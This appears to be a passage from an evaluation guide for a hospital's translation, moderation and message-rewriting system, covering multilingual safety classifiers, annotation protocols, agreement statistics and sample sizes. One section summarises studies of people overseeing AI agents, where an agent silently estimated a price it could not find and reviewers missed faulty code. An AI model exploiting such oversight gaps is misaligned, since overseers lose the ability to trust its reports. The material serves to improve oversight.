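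The classifiers compared in the study are older and smaller than those a hospital could choose today. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes one that reads 17 languages directly and was trained on 1.91 million examples, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* mentions another that covers 119 languages. Both were trained partly on machine translations of English safety data, so translation errors can still affect them. Test sentences translated from English are also unlikely to contain local slang such as "camello".

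Direct classifiers can also fail, by flagging too much or too little in languages other than English. For an early version of the classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the non-English training data contained only harmful examples, and the classifier flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Training on harmful and harmless examples in every language fixed this. *SingGuard* (2026) found that several other classifiers flagged too little in languages other than English. Their flags were usually correct and their accuracy looked good, but their recall fell sharply.

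### Separating translation errors from classifier errors

When the layer misses a threat, the hospital needs to know whether to replace the translator or the classifier. It can find out with a test on real messages:

1. Two people who speak the writers' dialect label each original message as harmful or harmless, without seeing the translation.
2. The system translates the message, and the classifier labels the translation.
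3. Where the labels disagree, a bilingual reviewer corrects any errors in the translation and leaves everything else as it is.
4. The classifier labels the corrected translation.

When the classifier gives a wrong verdict on a translated text, a reviewer can correct any errors in the translation and run the classifier again. If the correction makes the verdict right, the translation was at fault. If the translation had no errors to correct, the classifier was at fault. If the translation had an error but correcting it doesn't change the verdict, both need work. The reviewer should make the smallest possible correction, because a completely new translation might change the verdict just by being written in a different style.

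The numbers in this table are invented. In this example, the speakers labeled 200 of 1,000 Spanish messages harmful and the other 800 harmless. The classifier missed 50 of the harmful messages and flagged 40 of the harmless ones.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Harmful but missed | Harmless but flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Classifier | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Both | 6 | 4 | 10 |
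| Total | 50 | 40 | 90 |

The translator and the classifier contribute equally to the total errors, but the translator alone causes 60% of the misses, while the classifier alone causes 65% of the false alarms. The layer now catches 150 of 200 harmful messages, or 75%. Perfect translation would raise that to 90%, provided it didn't change any verdicts that are already correct. A classifier that made no mistakes on accurate translations would raise it to only 82%. A hospital worried about missed threats should therefore improve the translator first.

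The harmful messages should come from staff reports and random samples, not from the classifier's flags. The hospital can also run a Spanish classifier on the same 1,000 messages and compare its verdicts on the 200 harmful and 800 harmless ones with the layer's.

A correct verdict can still rest on a bad translation. The classifier might flag a message translated as "I'll kill you at 6 am" when the writer said 6 pm, and security staff would come at the wrong time. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the 910 messages with correct verdicts, using the MQM steps, and record any error that would mislead a moderator. If the system also translates replies into Spanish, those translations need a separate test, because a translator that works well in one direction may do badly in the other.

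## Where people still have to read both texts

Automatic checks fall short for two reasons. Sometimes the model misreads a message whose meaning is clear, which a better model may fix. At other times, careful readers disagree about what a message means or what counts as a change, so even a perfect model would have no agreed answer to match. The hospital needs people in both cases, either to correct the model or to decide the right answer.

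### Judgments that a measure can't settle

What counts as content is mainly a matter of agreement. In *LLM in the Loop*, the model judge and the similarity cutoff agreed on whether meaning was preserved with a kappa of only 0.55. (Kappa, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.) People also disagree about what is abusive. Annotators for *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a dataset of toxic language, reached an alpha of 0.56 after three rounds of training, and earlier datasets ranged from 0.46 to 0.64. Written criteria help, and *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) reports moderate agreement on toxic language without them and nearly perfect agreement between some annotators with them. With a good specification, a model can therefore decide much of what counts as content, and people can concentrate on messages the specification doesn't cover.

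Automatic measures often aren't accurate enough to check whether implied meaning has survived. In *AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote 10,500 abusive Arabic posts in four varieties of the language. Every rewrite had a cosine similarity above 0.70 with its source, the cutoff that *LLM in the Loop* used with another embedding model. Three native speakers then read the rewrites of 300 posts. Depending on the model and the variety, they found that 7% to 14% of the rewrites lost the meaning and 12% to 25% added something. El-Haj warns that a high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that sarcasm, presuppositions or a subtle stance survive.

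Readers may also disagree about what coded speech means. If staff on one ward say "he's gone for a coffee" to mean that a colleague is drinking again, a model will miss a meaning that his coworkers know. But people often choose such phrases to be able to deny the hidden meaning later, so even coworkers may disagree about a particular message.

Specialist facts usually have a right answer, but only some readers know it. In a trial by Bao and colleagues, most of the annotators were experts in detecting unsupported claims, yet they still struggled with European sports terms. A pharmacist can tell the hospital whether two abbreviations mean the same dose. But expertise may not settle whether a summary can omit the patient's weight, because, according to Liu and colleagues, medicine has no agreed standard for an acceptable summary.

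In a language without a tested measure, the measure can be inaccurate or the human readers can disagree with each other. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four models with human annotators. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were actually in Modern Standard Arabic. The annotators gave these a zero, as instructed, and agreed closely with each other (alpha above 0.90). The models had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores, so the models were wrong. For Maasai, agreement was very low both among the annotators and between annotators and models. A hospital that adds a language without a tested measure therefore has to test its readers before it can use them to test a measure.

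People must also write at least some of the test set's labels. If a model writes all of them, its mistakes count as correct answers, and nobody can measure its accuracy.

### How closely readers agree

The table gives agreement figures from several fields. It includes *LongNovel* (2026), which covers errors in summaries of novels, and *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), whose annotators compared original texts with copies containing planted errors. The studies use different statistics, so only large differences between rows mean much.

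| Study | Readers | Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* | Three crowd workers | Content kept after a change of sentiment | 0.17, or 0.30 with style words masked |
| Lai and colleagues | Two highly proficient English speakers | Content kept after a change of formality | 0.86 (style: 0.52) |
| El-Haj | Three native speakers | Meaning kept after detoxification | 0.72 |
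| Liu and colleagues | Three crowd workers | Ratings of summaries, including faithfulness | At least 0.7 |
| Bao and colleagues | Two or three annotators, mostly experts | Errors in difficult summaries | 0.75 for clear cases, 0.58 with doubtful ones |
| *LongNovel* | Two specialists in Chinese literature | Type of error in a summary | 1.00 for numbers, 0.82 for times |
| *Halluverse-M^3* | Trained annotators | Planted errors | 0.83 in English, 0.74 in Hindi |
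| Almaghout and colleagues | Two annotators at a time | Location of translation errors | F1 of 0.51 and 0.45 on two datasets |

People agree best on concrete errors such as a wrong number. They agree much less about exactly where an error lies. Almaghout and colleagues counted a single shared character as a match, yet the F1 for text missing from a translation was only 0.20. In *Real-World Summarization*, two people marked errors in hotel descriptions, and their F1 was between 0.11 and 0.34, depending on the descriptions and how strict the matching was. The hospital should therefore compare which required claim each reader thinks is wrong, as well as which words they marked.

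Raw percentages make agreement look better than it is. El-Haj's readers gave the same answer on meaning 95.3% of the time, but they also judged that about nine in ten rewrites kept the meaning. Readers answering at random in those proportions would already agree about 83.5% of the time, which gives:

kappa = (0.953 − 0.835) / (1 − 0.835) = 0.72

The problem gets worse when errors are rare. If 2% of rewrites contain drift, two readers who each flag a random 2% will agree on 96% of them, but their kappa will be about zero.

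The tasks in the table differ too much to show whether experts are better than crowd workers, who are paid to do small jobs online. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) has a closer comparison. Highly skilled professional translators found 65% of the errors marked under a common annotation method, while annotators using that method found 52% of the professionals' errors. Two automatic detectors found 33% to 44% of the professionals' errors.

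Models may already match crowd workers at marking errors in a text. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had both mark errors in texts such as weather forecasts written from data. The models made mistakes at a similar rate to the crowd workers, who had passed a qualification test. A hospital can use crowd workers to judge whether a rewrite sounds insulting, but it needs clinical staff to check doses.

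### An annotation protocol

The hospital can use this procedure to label a test set or audit a live system:

1. Choose at least three readers who know the language, the dialect and the subject. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, calls three the practical minimum for a stable alpha.
2. Have them all try the task on 30 to 50 pairs of texts. Discuss the disagreements and clarify the specification.
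3. Show the source, the output and the specification together. Hide the automatic verdicts and don't reveal which outputs contain planted changes.
4. Ask for differences first. Readers mark the words in the output, or in the source if something is missing. For each difference, they state whether the specification allows it, how severe it is and why.
5. Then ask for an overall verdict on content, separate from fluency. The most severe error decides the verdict.
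6. Calculate agreement from the independent answers, separately for each type of error.
7. Let the readers discuss their disagreements, but don't force a consensus. Keep the original answers and the reasons.

Asking for differences first helps because people tend to forgive a single error in an otherwise correct text. *Averaging Bias* compared people's verdicts on whole summaries with five models' verdicts on each sentence. In theory, one unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful, but on two of four datasets, people's verdicts followed the average sentence verdict more closely than the worst one, whichever model judged the sentences. Results on the other two were mixed. A reader with this habit might approve a long handover note that has one wrong time.

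Agreement between annotators has to be calculated from the answers they gave before discussion. In Bao and colleagues' project, it was sometimes as low as 0 when annotators worked alone and rose sharply after they talked. The higher figure shows that they could settle those cases together, but they might still judge the next message differently.

The remaining disagreements are also useful. If two readers accept "soon" in place of "right away" and the third thinks it weakens the message, the ward needs to decide whether words about urgency count as emphasis or as a time. If readers can't agree on what a message accuses someone of, the rewriter should leave similar messages unchanged.

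To compare several rewriters, the hospital can show their outputs side by side, as *Contrastive ESA* (2026) does with translations. That method also describes what each range of scores means. A score from 45 to 60, for example, means the translation conveys the main ideas but has noticeable inaccuracies or omissions. To find more errors, a second reader can revise the first reader's marks, a method tested in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025). The revised marks aren't independent of the first reader's, so they shouldn't count towards the agreement figure.

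### What reviewers miss

People following a careful procedure may still not read carefully. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants could see a long list of the agent's actions, with summaries in between. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

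The second study tested three shorter displays. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was right, and could still open the full record.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it shows a sensible plan and hides the errors made in carrying it out. But each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap between displays.

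The third study compared the full record with and without the checklist. Participants were right 77% of the time with the checklist and 73% without it, which is no meaningful improvement. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also reports overconfidence, in a larger experiment. In it, 36 people supervised a coding agent whose programs sometimes contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, yet they missed the fault in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

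Participants' alertness seemed to fade quickly. Right after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, they caught 12 of 24 hidden faults. When one faultless task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. These samples are small, but the same effect could matter for a hospital's reviewers, who may see hundreds of correct rewrites between two bad ones.

Experienced professionals don't read everything either. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise software agents. According to the summary of those interviews in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the developers relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review.

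These studies concern agents, and comparing two short messages is easier than checking a program. But a model judge's tidy list of differences could mislead a reviewer in the same way as the flowchart. Reviewers should compare the two texts themselves before reading the list.

The hospital should also test its reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare cases where their oversight matters most, and it treats the quality of oversight as something an organization can measure. Planting a few changes in the review queue each week would show how many the reviewers catch, and might keep them alert.

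### Whether people or models are better annotators

Some recent evidence favors models over the original human labels. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified unsupported claims in two older collections of news summaries. Two people then reviewed cases where the models and the original human label didn't all agree. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one collection and 55 of 63 from the other.

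The design favored the models, though. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the models' reasons before deciding. When both models contradicted the label, both were initially counted as wrong, so a review could only raise their scores. The reviewers also didn't check summaries where the models and the label agreed, even though all three could have missed the same error.

*Averaging Bias* supports the view that human labels miss errors. All five models flagged at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful, depending on the dataset. One person checked 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. In translation, Popov and colleagues' combination of three models likewise found more severe errors than a professional linguist did.

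Other results favor people. Almaghout and colleagues made 44 comparisons across languages and types of text. Their best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other in eight comparisons, and significantly worse in 20. None of the four models tested is among the strongest now available, and two ran without reasoning, so current models may do better. The researchers caution that when people agree little with each other, a model can beat that level of agreement without being fit to replace them.

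The two sets of findings are compatible because they measure different things. Models are good at finding possible errors that a tired reader overlooks, while people are still better at some judgments of language and have to decide what the specification should mean. The hospital can use both models and readers by having readers mark a text alone, then showing them any possible errors only the models found. It should save both sets of marks, because a model's confident explanation may persuade readers to accept a false alarm.

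### Which outputs people should read

A live system produces too many outputs for people to read them all. The hospital should send them four groups:

- **Flagged outputs**, including those with suspected threats or refusals. Most flags will be false alarms when drift is rare, so reviewers need time to examine each one.
- **High-stakes outputs**, such as messages that change a dose or mention an allergy, even if they pass every check.
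- **Outputs on which the measures disagree**, for example when the model judge finds no change but the claim check reports a missing time.
- **A random sample of the rest**, to look for errors that all the measures miss.

Cases where detectors disagree are a good use of expert time because, as Bao and colleagues point out, detectors can catch obvious errors by themselves. But similarity scores shouldn't be counted among the detectors, because they would be low for correct rewrites that use new wording, and those rewrites would fill the experts' queue.

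Only the random sample shows how often errors occur among outputs that nobody would otherwise read. The other three groups are unusual by design, so their error rate can't be applied to the rest.

One reviewer is enough for most live cases because the specification requires the system to deliver the original message when in doubt. The random sample and the test set need three reviewers because the hospital uses these two sets to judge the measures.

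### How many random outputs to read

Suppose three readers check 300 random outputs and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. But a 1% error rate would still mean 100 bad outputs in 10,000, and any of them could contain a wrong dose.

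| Outputs read | Errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Bad outputs this allows per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 160 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 10 |

The calculation assumes that the readers catch every error. If they catch only 60% of planted changes, the limit for 300 clean outputs rises to 0.0099/0.6, or about 1.7%, which allows about 170 bad outputs in 10,000.

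Finding no errors in a sample is also weak evidence about small groups within it. If only 30 of the 300 messages were in Spanish, the error rate for Spanish messages could still be almost 10%. The hospital should draw a separate sample for each language, and new samples whenever the rewriter changes.
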